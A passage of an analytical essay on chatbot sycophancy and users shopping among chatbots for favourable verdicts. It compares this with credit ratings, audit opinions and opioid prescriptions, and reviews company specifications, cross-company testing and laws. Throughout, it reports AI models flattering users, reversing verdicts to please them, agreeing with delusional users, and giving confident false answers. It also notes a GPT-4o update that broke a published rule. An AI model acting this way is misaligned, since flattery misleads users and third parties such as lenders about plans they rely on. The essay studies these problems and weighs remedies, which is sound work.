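Personalities have less predictable effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models more and less agreeable characters to play. The agreeable character greatly changed the sycophancy of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but changed that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B much less. Playing any explicit character made some models less sycophantic. A chatbot can evidently be friendly without giving a favourable verdict, so a standard for candour wouldn't have to forbid friendliness.

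Instructions can also make a model more candid. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) presented the same situations to nine open-weight models in eight ways. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more sycophantic, while asking for an independent judgment tended to make them less so. A founder who wants to check an idea can get a better assessment by asking for an independent judgment.

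People also push a model towards agreement without meaning to. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of someone else had almost no effect, and the rise shrank to 2.4 points when a long, unrelated conversation separated the user's profile from the question. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who sounded closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with those who sounded open to it. The users in the test were invented, and real chatbots may store less about people or place it less prominently.

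### Who an ordered yes misleads

Suppose again that half of all plans are sound and that an ordinary chatbot judges 70% of them correctly, so that its yes means a 70% chance of a sound plan. If a founder instructs it to be supportive, it approves 95% of sound plans and 90% of unsound ones, so its yes now means a 51% chance. The founder, who wrote the instruction, has good reason to give the yes almost no weight. The bank sees only the printout, assumes the founder asked an ordinary question, and puts the chance that the plan is sound at 70%.

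The bank can't easily tell the difference by reading. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect from a reply alone whether a model had reversed its verdict to please the user. The best detector averaged about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Two language models that judged the replies without special training scored 55% and 52%. Asking for the full conversation may not help either, because a saved instruction need not appear in it. The bank would do better to put the plan to a chatbot itself.

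The founder can still be misled. They may have forgotten an instruction they saved months ago, or never have realised that a profile was affecting the replies. Even a founder who remembers the instruction knows only that the reply is one-sided, not which objections it left out. Maier and colleagues also found that people who notice flattery sometimes trust the adviser anyway.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't show how much a model's agreement misleads a user who told it to agree. Their participants didn't know that one version of the chatbot had the extra instruction, so they couldn't allow for it. Participants who had written the instruction themselves might have discounted the reply more heavily, or might have wanted so much to believe it that knowing about the instruction made little difference. An experiment could test this by having some participants write the instruction.

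### Why an exit may not decide what most people hear

An agreement can change most answers even if users have a way to avoid it. Suppose 100 founders with unsound plans each ask one chatbot once, and an agreement lowers every hosted chatbot's approval rate from 50% to 10%. Undeserved approvals fall from 50 to 10. If five of the founders switch to a service that approves everything, the total is 14.5. About 44 would have to switch to bring the total back to 50.

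Defaults, cost and effort currently make an exodus on that scale unlikely. Most chatbot users open only one app, usually one of a few hosted products. Open-weight use is also concentrated. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that only the most successful models win any adoption. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen accounted for 46% of all downloads by March 2026 and 69% of new adapted versions in February 2026. An agreement that included a handful of open-weight developers would therefore shape the starting behaviour of most of these models, although others could still alter it.

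Effort is less of a barrier to using instructions, which take seconds to write and work on the chatbot the founder already has. An agreement would have to specify what a candid model should do when a user tells it to take their side. The model could, for example, argue the founder's case and say that the founder had asked it to. If models simply complied, the agreement would mainly protect people who don't give such an instruction. They are also the people who would otherwise mistake flattery for an ordinary answer.

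The adoption figures don't show how many people choose open-weight models to get a favourable answer. According to Mozilla, developers rank cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. *Why LLMs Give In* notes that privacy rules push clinics towards running models themselves. On OpenRouter, roleplay made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models handled. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser content filters are part of the attraction, but people who want less restricted stories don't necessarily want a model to approve a decision about a lease.

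Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to people's prompts or the models' replies. They relied on software that sorted about 0.25% of requests into topics. If the founder had taken the plan to an open-weight model after three discouraging replies, the data would have included the model, the amount of text and perhaps a label such as "business".

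## Credit ratings, audits and prescriptions

Long before chatbots, companies shopped for credit ratings and audit opinions, and patients shopped for prescriptions. Regulators responded differently in each market. Some made a record of earlier attempts, some required someone to check that record, and some relied on a common standard for the judgment. Researchers have measured enough of the results to show which remedies changed behaviour, though differences between these markets and chatbots limit the comparison.

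### Credit ratings

A bank that sells a bond usually pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the seller of a complicated security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only those whose ratings it used. Investors saw only the ratings the seller used.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this arrangement can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In its model, each agency's estimate is unbiased, the seller chooses which ratings to publish, and investors don't correct for that choice. Inflation increases with how much the agencies disagree. Suppose three agencies' estimates for a simple bond scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.2 notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.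 Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest of the three is on average 0.17 notches too high, so the seller gains little by approaching two more agencies. For a complex bundle of mortgages, where the standard deviation might be two notches, the highest is on average 1.7 notches too high.

Published ratings can therefore become inflated because products are more complex, even if the agencies are as honest as before. Extra competition increases the inflation. With five agencies to choose from, the highest rating in this example is 2.3 notches too high. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider a system in which investors order the ratings themselves. That reduces the bias, but investors might then buy so few ratings that the market for them collapses.

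Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, agencies may understate risk to win business, sellers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency weighs its fee against the damage to its reputation if a bond it rated highly defaults. For example, if the fee is worth 1 and getting caught would cost 10, inflating the rating pays when the chance of getting caught is 5%, but not when it is 20%. In a 2009 version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting or the expected cost to reputation is lower.

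They also find that, because sellers shop, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly if the way they rate stays the same. Bolton and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. Sellers would pay before they learn the rating, so an agency couldn't earn a fee by offering a better one. Sellers would also have to disclose every rating an agency produced, so they couldn't hide the bad ones.

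Evidence on how much sellers shopped is mixed. If sellers hide bad ratings, a security with only one rating should tend to be worse than it looks, because the missing ratings may have been unfavourable. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found this pattern in structured securities, which divide the income from a pool of loans into slices with different levels of risk. By January 2008, agencies were more likely to have downgraded slices with a single rating than those with more than one, and the downgrades of single-rated slices tended to be more severe.

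*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite in structured securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Top-rated slices with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one. In what the paper calls catering, the agencies also raised ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An earlier study of 916 CDOs, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), found that before April 2007, 91.2% of those with one agency's top rating met only that agency's own default standard for the grade below.

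Ordinary corporate bonds show little sign of ratings shopping. In *Tiebreaker* (2012), Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann tested several explanations for why companies get an additional rating, usually from the smaller agency Fitch. They found support only for the explanation that the extra rating can help a bond qualify as "investment grade", which matters under many investors' rules. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all large US corporate bonds whether or not the company likes the result, so companies can't easily hide either rating. This gives some support to disclosure as a remedy, but corporate bonds are also simpler than mortgage securities, and Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts little shopping for simple products anyway.

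In June 2008, the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that was much like the remedy Bolton and colleagues propose. The agencies would charge for reviewing mortgage securities even if the seller then chose a rival, and would disclose which deals they had reviewed. The market for new mortgage securities had almost disappeared by then, so the agreement applied to few deals.

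Disclosure also does nothing about catering. If every agency has become too lenient in order to keep its clients, investors who see all the ratings will see several that are too high.

### Audits

An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Most opinions are clean, but some contain a warning, most often that the company may not survive the coming year. A warning can lower the share price and make it harder for the company to borrow. A company that replaces its auditor to avoid a warning is opinion shopping.

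Early US studies looked for opinion shopping by comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found no general improvement and concluded that it was futile. Clive Lennox argues that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose a struggling company received a warning last year and has a 60% chance of another if it keeps its auditor, but only a 40% chance if it switches. If it switches and gets a warning anyway, a before-and-after comparison shows no improvement, even though switching improved its odds.

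Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore estimated what would have happened if each company had made the opposite choice. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, explains the method and applies it to the United States. It has two steps. The first uses companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that dismissed them, and estimates how the chance of a warning depends on the previous opinion, on the company's finances, and on whether the auditor is new. Every company then has two probabilities:

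*P*₀ = the chance of a warning if it keeps its auditor

*P*₁ = the chance of a warning if it switches

The second step tests whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when *P*₀ − *P*₁ was larger. If companies ignored the opinion they were likely to get, this difference should not help predict dismissals.

It did help in both countries. The American data cover 828 dismissals and 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor between 1996 and 1998. New auditors were more lenient than existing ones towards companies whose last opinion contained a warning, and somewhat stricter towards companies whose last opinion was clean. Lennox attributes 142 of the dismissals (17.1%) to opinion shopping. In those cases, switching lowered the chance of a warning by an average of 18.0 percentage points, while in the other dismissals it raised the chance by an average of 1.7 points. The average improvement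 across all 828 was under two points, which is why the simpler comparison did not show the effect.

The 17.1% is a rough estimate. Lennox counts a dismissal as shopping whenever *P*₀ exceeds *P*₁, so a company that wanted lower fees and happened to have received a warning the year before could be among the 142. The method also assumes that an auditor would treat companies with the same figures on paper alike, whether or not they were the kind of company that switches. The timing of the dismissals does support Lennox's reading. Those classed as shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest, which fits with companies waiting to see what opinion the old auditor was likely to give. They may also have wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

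All of this happened under a rule designed to expose it. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, enforced by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies the SEC supervises to report any change of auditor. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, gives the deadline as four business days. According to SEC guidance, a company whose auditor leaves must report any disagreements with that auditor over the two most recent financial years and the months since. It must also report certain warnings in the auditor's opinions, and ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether the company's account is correct.

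Another clause requires the company to say whether, before hiring the new auditor, it consulted them about how to account for a particular transaction or what kind of opinion they might give. In a 2008 filing reproduced by the legal publisher PLI, a company that had replaced KPMG with PricewaterhouseCoopers stated that it had not consulted the new firm on any of these matters in the previous two years. The clause covers only the auditor the company ends up hiring, so if the company had sounded out other firms and found them too strict, this part of the filing wouldn't mention them.

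The American rule probably deters some shopping. Lennox cites research in which share prices fell after companies disclosed disagreements with a departing auditor, which managers would want to avoid. British companies at the time didn't even have to tell the London Stock Exchange about a change of auditor. But Lennox found shopping in both countries, and we don't know how much more there would have been in America without the rule.

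In American companies, an audit committee made up of board members oversees the hiring and firing of auditors. These committees approved 37.8% of the dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping and 64.7% of the others. Lennox checked the number of committee meetings and found no sign that the committees had stayed out of the shopping cases. When committees disapproved of shopping, their independent members were more likely to leave afterwards, either because they resigned in protest or because managers got rid of them. The dismissals went ahead even when committees disapproved, but the data include only dismissals that took place, so they can't show how many the committees prevented.

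The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave audit committees more power over the choice of auditor. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports on research into more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, which found that such companies could still find auditors less likely to warn about their condition. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used Lennox's method and found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firm. It found no evidence that they succeeded by shopping among partners within a firm, although earlier research had found this in China.

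Auditors in one country also share detailed accounting and auditing rules, but old and new auditors still differed enough for companies to benefit from shopping around. Auditors have to forecast whether a company will survive another year, and two competent auditors can follow the same rules and reach different conclusions. A forecast about the founder's shop leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

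### Prescriptions

Opioid painkillers are effective but addictive, and a patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe more can try another doctor. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, estimated from American pharmacy records for 2008 that 0.7% of people who bought opioids on prescription were probably doing this. These patients obtained an average of 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers, and accounted for 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions.

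Each of those doctors saw only one patient asking for one prescription. American states therefore set up registries, known as prescription drug monitoring programs, which collect pharmacy records and let a doctor see what others have already prescribed to a patient. At first most states let doctors choose whether to check, and few doctors did. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) notes that in the first year of Florida's registry, fewer than one in ten physicians had even created a login. When New York made checking compulsory in 2013, searches rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000.

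Buchmueller and Carey used that difference between states to separate the effect of keeping a registry from that of requiring doctors to check it. They analysed claims from 2007 to 2013 under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and compared changes in states that adopted each kind of law with changes in states that didn't. Registries that doctors didn't have to check had no detectable effect on misuse. Where states made checking compulsory, the share of people with prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%.

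These are percentages of small numbers. According to NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* (2017), a summary of the study, 2.3% of opioid users had five or more prescribers within six months. A fall of 8% would bring that to about 2.1%. By this measure, most of the people who used many doctors continued to do so.

The effect also depended on how broad the duty was. Some states required doctors to check only if they were suspicious, while five required it for almost every patient. The broad laws reduced excessive quantities the most, but even the weaker ones reduced shopping. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest laws reduced prescribing after emergency department visits.

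Other evidence is more favourable to voluntary checking. *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*, an Australian study of primary care, found that the rate of people seeing several prescribers for monitored medicines fell after voluntary checking began, relative to the rate for other medicines. But 96% of these multiple-prescriber episodes were within a single clinic, where colleagues often share patients and files, so many may not have involved a search for a more willing doctor.

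### Information or inconvenience

When Kentucky made checking compulsory, most of the effect came from the nuisance of having to check rather than from what doctors learned. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) studied emergency departments, because patients there generally can't choose their doctor and the doctors are short of time. It compared prescribing in Kentucky before and after the change with prescribing in states that had no such law.

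Alpert and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing patients who had an opioid prescription in the past six months with patients who hadn't. The registry holds no recent opioid prescriptions for the second group that could put a doctor off, so any fall in prescribing to them must come from the effort of logging in and searching. Doctors face the same inconvenience with the first group but may also find something worrying in the record, so the extra fall in prescribing to that group measures the effect of information. This works if the inconvenience affects prescribing equally for both groups, which Alpert and colleagues assume only for patients with similar diagnoses.

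By this calculation, inconvenience explains 69% of the fall in prescribing and information 31%. Among patients without a recent history of opioids, prescribing didn't change for conditions such as fractures, where opioids are clearly appropriate, but it dropped considerably for conditions such as low back pain, where they usually aren't. Doctors seem to have put up with the extra step when they thought the patient needed the drug.

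The split covers all opioid prescribing after emergency visits, and most of the patients weren't shopping. Among patients with a recent history, prescribing fell most for those whose records showed signs of doctor shopping or very high doses, so the 31% probably understates how much the record mattered for shoppers.

### Where the patients went

Avilova (2021) points out in *Regulation attenuation* that because states adopted registries at different times, patients seeking opioids could avoid monitoring by crossing into a state without one. Buchmueller and Carey found that after a state made checking the registry compulsory, the share of opioids its residents obtained from out-of-state prescribers rose by about a third of a standard deviation. They found no significant fall in opioid poisonings.

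Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, also tracked heroin use and deaths, using commercial insurance claims, surveys, death records and hospital data. They counted every electronic registry, with or without a duty to check, and found that opioid prescriptions fell by 14%, while the number of people who reported using heroin rose by 9%. In their preferred estimate, one person started using heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids. Deaths from prescription opioids fell, but deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by about 14%, and total deaths didn't change.

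Outcomes were less grim in the Australian state of Victoria. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* found that emergency visits related to opioids fell after checking the registry became mandatory in 2020, while visits related to other substances rose briefly. Hospital admissions didn't change. Australia also tightened its rules on subsidised opioids that year, so the registry may not explain all of these changes.

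The registries made it harder to collect prescriptions from many doctors. Whether people were better off depended on what they did next. If one person in six switches to heroin and the other five stop taking opioids, the policy does no net good when heroin is at least six times as dangerous as the pills.

### How far the comparison reaches

A person who asks several chatbots about a business plan resembles each of these clients in some ways, but the differences affect which remedies could apply to chatbot use.

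| Opinion | Who relies on it | What another try takes | Who can see the earlier tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | Investors | Approaching another agency | The seller and the agencies, unless a rule requires disclosure |
| Audit opinion | Investors and lenders | Changing auditors | Anyone who reads the company's filings, in the United States |
| Opioid prescription | The patient and the pharmacist | Another appointment | Doctors and pharmacists who check the registry |
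| Chatbot's verdict on a plan | The founder, and sometimes a bank | A few seconds | The founder |

Patients resemble the founder most in how they search, since each attempt is fairly easy and no doctor need know about the last one. But a patient needs a prescription to get the drug from a pharmacy, whereas a founder can sign the lease even if every chatbot discourages it. Registries work by giving the record to someone who lacked it and who can refuse. There is no such person when a founder acts alone, and the founder already has the complete record.

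Most of the effect in Kentucky would also be missing with chatbots. It came from the inconvenience to busy doctors, who responded by prescribing less. Software can look up records instantly, as often as needed. The information itself could still have an effect if a third chatbot took into account a record of two earlier refusals.

The founder who takes a printout to the bank is closer to a company with a new auditor. The bank would like to know which other chatbots the founder consulted and what they said, much as investors want to know why the last auditor left. Item 304 can require companies to disclose why an auditor left because a company has one principal auditor at a time, a change is hard to conceal, and the departing auditor can contradict the company's account. A founder can leave out a discouraging chatbot unnoticed, and no chatbot company writes to the bank to object, so a bank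 that asked for a full list would have to take the founder's word for it.

Chatbots already have one feature that Bolton and colleagues recommend for credit ratings. Monthly subscribers pay before asking, and the company keeps the money whatever the answer. This removes the direct link between a favourable answer and a fee, but a disappointed user can still cancel next month. The resulting pressure to please users is closer to the catering that Griffin and colleagues found, in which agencies relaxed their judgments to keep up with a lenient rival. That pressure would remain even if everyone could see every answer.

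The shift to heroin is a poor guide to what would happen if the popular chatbots became more candid. Heroin is far more dangerous than the pills it replaced, but undeserved approval from an obscure chatbot leads to much the same bad lease as undeserved approval from a popular one. Founders who switched chatbots to get approval would therefore reduce the benefit of the change without making it harmful overall. Far more than one in six might switch, though, because trying another chatbot takes less effort and courage than buying heroin.

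A shared record of questions would also invade privacy much more than a registry of prescriptions does. A registry covers only a limited list of drugs, but police may use the data to investigate fraud or the resale of drugs, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*. The US Supreme Court upheld the monitoring of prescriptions in 1977, as Reason Foundation's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* recounts, and every state now has a registry. A record that could reveal shopping between chatbots would have to identify the same person across competing companies and store what they asked about their illnesses, debts and marriages. People who knew about it might stop asking the questions they most needed advice on.

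Such a record would also be hard to interpret. Physicians complained that they couldn't always tell what a prescription history meant, and a history of questions would be more ambiguous, since it wouldn't distinguish checking from shopping any better than usage logs do. A prescription history can at least show a suspicious quantity, such as more than seven months' supply in six months, but there is no clear point at which someone has asked too many questions about a lease.

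A common standard for chatbots' answers would need no record of who asked what. Auditors' experience suggests that it would narrow the differences between chatbots without removing them. Skreta and Veldkamp's reasoning implies that halving the spread of the chatbots' marks would also halve what a founder gains by keeping only the best one. But if the marks were too generous on average, the standard would leave the founder with three chatbots that gave similar marks, all of them too high.

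## Whether candour needs common rules

Companies could agree on a minimum standard of candour, or somebody could test every company's models in the same way and publish the scores. Courts and journals could require anyone who relies on a chatbot's answer to disclose all the answers they got, and legislatures could pass laws. By December 2026 there were examples of each, but most rules that mentioned sycophancy were still ones that companies had written for themselves.

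### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes fixed rules, which mostly concern serious harm, from defaults, which users can change. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A founder who is enthusiastic about their shop should therefore get the same facts as one who isn't, but a founder who asks for a pep talk may get one. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, and says it aims to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than revenue.

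OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. In August it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters when a founder writes "since the rent is reasonable" and then asks about something else. In October it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in substance. Users can still override the defaults.

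These rules cover ordinary advice, but they don't always require a verdict. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to give information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the model in the approved reply declines to give direct advice, mentions index funds and offers to set out the case for and against. When another asks whether to leave a partner, the model in the approved reply says that only the user can decide. Such replies can't mislead anyone with an undeserved yes, but a founder who wants a verdict has a reason to try another chatbot.

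Anthropic's constitution covers all of Claude's conversations too. It counts calibration as part of honesty, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic concedes that Claude may fall short of the document and promises to report discrepancies, for example in its models' system cards. Any rival could adopt the same rules, because Anthropic, in *Claude's new constitution*, places the text under a licence that lets anyone use it without permission.

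Neither document binds other companies, and the company that wrote each one can change it at any time. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, points out that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update broke a rule the company had already published. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Companies can also drop their safeguards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that in the same month as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before releasing a model.

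### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found sycophancy in several models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations. The exercise gave AI companies a way to report on each other's products. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug example, full disclosure is an equilibrium because companies can do this.

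The results can't be used to rank the companies, though. OpenAI (2025) warns that the comparison was not like for like, since each company knew its own models better, and that the situations were deliberately difficult. A user with delusions is also very different from a founder with a lease. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes that the test did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the results came out.

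One of OpenAI's findings shows why honesty is hard to score. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bold one declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the bold model wins by 10 points to zero. If a wrong answer loses two points, the cautious model wins, with −15 against −30. Whoever designs a shared test must choose that penalty, and so partly decides which company looks more honest.

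OpenAI has since published Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for checking whether its models follow its own rules. A company with laxer rules could do well on its own version of such a test, so comparing companies requires a common one. For ordinary advice, the closest to a common test is work by outside researchers, such as Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models on economic decisions and Jiang and colleagues' test of reversed verdicts. The researchers didn't need any company's consent for these public tests, but no company is bound by them, and a founder choosing a chatbot has probably never seen the scores.

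A shared test of business advice could give every model the same past business plans, presented sometimes by a user who hopes for approval and sometimes by one who hopes for rejection. If a model approves 55% of the plans for the first user and 35% for the second, its approval rate has shifted 20 percentage points toward what the user hopes to hear. A model that approved everything would show no shift, so the testers would also have to check verdicts and stated confidence against what happened to the businesses. They could also publish the ecosystem agreement rate for the unsound plans, which no company is responsible for or likely to report.

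Developers might train their models to do well on the published questions, so the testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI says that more standardisation would make such exercises easier, and that independent bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could help provide it.

Published scores could also change what companies gain from candour. Before opening a shop, a founder can't tell whether a chatbot's answer about the plan is accurate, but could look up how often each chatbot had approved plans that later failed. It is unclear whether many people would look.

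### What the law reaches

On 9 December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to a list of changes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists the signatories, who came from both Democratic-led and Republican-led states.

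Several items on the list involve shared measurement. Companies should test models for sycophancy before release, publish the results, let independent auditors check the models, and count complaints about sycophancy. To address the causes, they should teach reply raters about sycophancy and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. A company that can't stop dangerous flattery should recall the product and tell users who may have received harmful replies. That notice might come too late to help, for example if a founder signed a lease weeks before learning that the chatbot had been too encouraging.

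The letter's signatories argue that companies may already have duties under state law to warn customers of risks, avoid selling defective products and refrain from deceptive practices. The letter itself creates no new legal duty. Its definition of sycophancy covers "overly flattering or agreeable responses" and urging impulsive actions, so in principle it could cover the lease. But the harms it describes are deaths, psychosis, violence and the abuse of children, and a prosecutor with limited staff would presumably start with those. The recipients include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the company behind Grok, but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

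California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, binds companies that operate companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Some general chatbots might fit the definition, but the law doesn't require them to give a frank opinion of a business plan, and it sets no test for sycophancy.

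Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A founder who lost their savings might have suffered significant harm, but they would still have to show that the chatbot had used such a technique and that it had impaired their ability to make an informed decision. An unduly cheerful reply with a few caveats probably wouldn't qualify.

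China's internet regulator has focused on services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Its draft rules of December 2025 would forbid providers of these services from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. This wording comes closer than California's to covering bad advice, but the rules may not apply to an ordinary assistant that answers a question about rent without playing a character.

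All three governments wrote these rules to address manipulation or emotional dependence. Ordinary overoptimism is harder to legislate against because each instance is small and may be an honest mistake.

### When someone uses an answer as evidence

When someone shows a chatbot's answer to somebody else, the problem of shopping for a favourable answer can be addressed without AI companies' cooperation. A judge can order a party to disclose how it got the answer, and a journal can reject a paper that doesn't disclose this. Either could ask for every reply, along with the model, the wording, any saved instructions and the number of attempts. Judge Newsom's ten runs of each query are a voluntary example of such disclosure, and Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every set-up they tried.

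This kind of disclosure doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is true. But the bank can't prove that a founder left out a reply, so a disclosure rule works best where lying carries a penalty, as it does in court.

A reader can avoid the problem by asking the models again directly. The bank could send each applicant's plan to five models it had chosen in advance and follow the majority. If each model is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the models give a single shared answer 60% of the time and err independently otherwise, the figure falls to about 75%, still a little better than one model. The founder can't discard an unfavourable reply, but still writes the plan and can leave out the rent.

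None of this helps founders who shop only to reassure themselves, because they have already seen every reply.

### If some companies refuse

A shared minimum standard of conduct would reach those founders. It might require a model to state the main objection to a plan, to say how sure it is, and not to change its verdict just because the user hopes for another one. If a user asks the model to take their side, it could do so and label the reply as advocacy. OpenAI's rule that users must override objectivity explicitly already partly does this, and the company says the rule is meant to keep such shifts "transparent and legible".

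Suppose ten independent models each approve an unsound plan 30% of the time, and following the minimum lowers a model's rate to 5%. The table gives a founder's chance of getting at least one undeserved yes from models chosen at random.

| Models that follow the minimum | Founder asks one model | Founder asks three | Founder asks all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Five | 17.5% | 44% | 87% |
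| Nine | 7.5% | 21% | 56% |
| All ten | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Partial adoption helps everyone in the table, but most of the benefit to persistent shoppers comes from the later adopters. When five companies follow the minimum, founders who ask one model get half of the possible improvement, while those who ask all ten get less than a fifth. For founders who ask all ten, the tenth company's adoption brings more improvement than the first five combined.

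Full adoption doesn't end shopping, because someone with an unsound plan who tries ten models, each with a 5% chance of approving it, still has a 40% chance of getting a yes. But it does make that yes more reliable. Suppose half of all plans are sound and each model approves 70% of the sound ones, both before and after the change. When a shopper gets a yes from at least one of ten models, the chance that the plan is sound is 51% if no company follows the minimum, 64% if nine do and 71% if all do. With full adoption, a shopper's yes is therefore about as reliable as a single model's yes was before.

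The calculation assumes that the company that refuses carries on as before. If it instead advertised a supportive chatbot that approved unsound plans, a founder who knew about it might have a 90% chance of getting such a plan approved with one question. Open-weight models and private instructions make it likely that some chatbot like this will be available whatever the large companies agree, though most people would probably not seek it out.

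### Whether a company loses by acting alone

Common rules are most valuable if a company loses users by being candid, as in one version of the two-firm game. A voluntary agreement may then be hardest to sustain when almost every company has joined. Suppose each of ten companies has 100 users, and a tenth of a candid company's users would leave for an agreeable rival. The first company to become candid loses 10 users. Once nine are candid, the remaining one has grown from 100 users to 190, which shows the others how much they might gain by being the only exception. A law that applied to all ten would remove that temptation.

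Some evidence suggests that users would leave a more candid chatbot. Just over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the supportive chatbot, and many users complained when GPT-5 seemed colder.

Companies have reduced flattery without waiting for their rivals. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If flattery were essential to keeping users, it would be odd to cut it for the people who can leave most easily. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change, and the announcement doesn't explain why. Those subscribers may already have had a less flattering model, or OpenAI may have wanted to try the change on other users first.

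Companies have a commercial reason to avoid the most obvious flattery. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that sycophantic conversations can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no preference for extra flattery. So a company may have good reason to remove flattery that users notice, even if its competitors don't. Flattery that users don't notice, such as leaving out the third objection to a lease, is a harder problem. Removing it would make the product seem less pleasant without earning the company much credit, so a common rule could do more here.

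If candour attracts users, a binding agreement is unnecessary and could do harm by giving companies a target they have no reason to exceed. Published scores would be useful either way, because they would let a candid company prove that it is candid and would expose a flattering one if users turned out to care.

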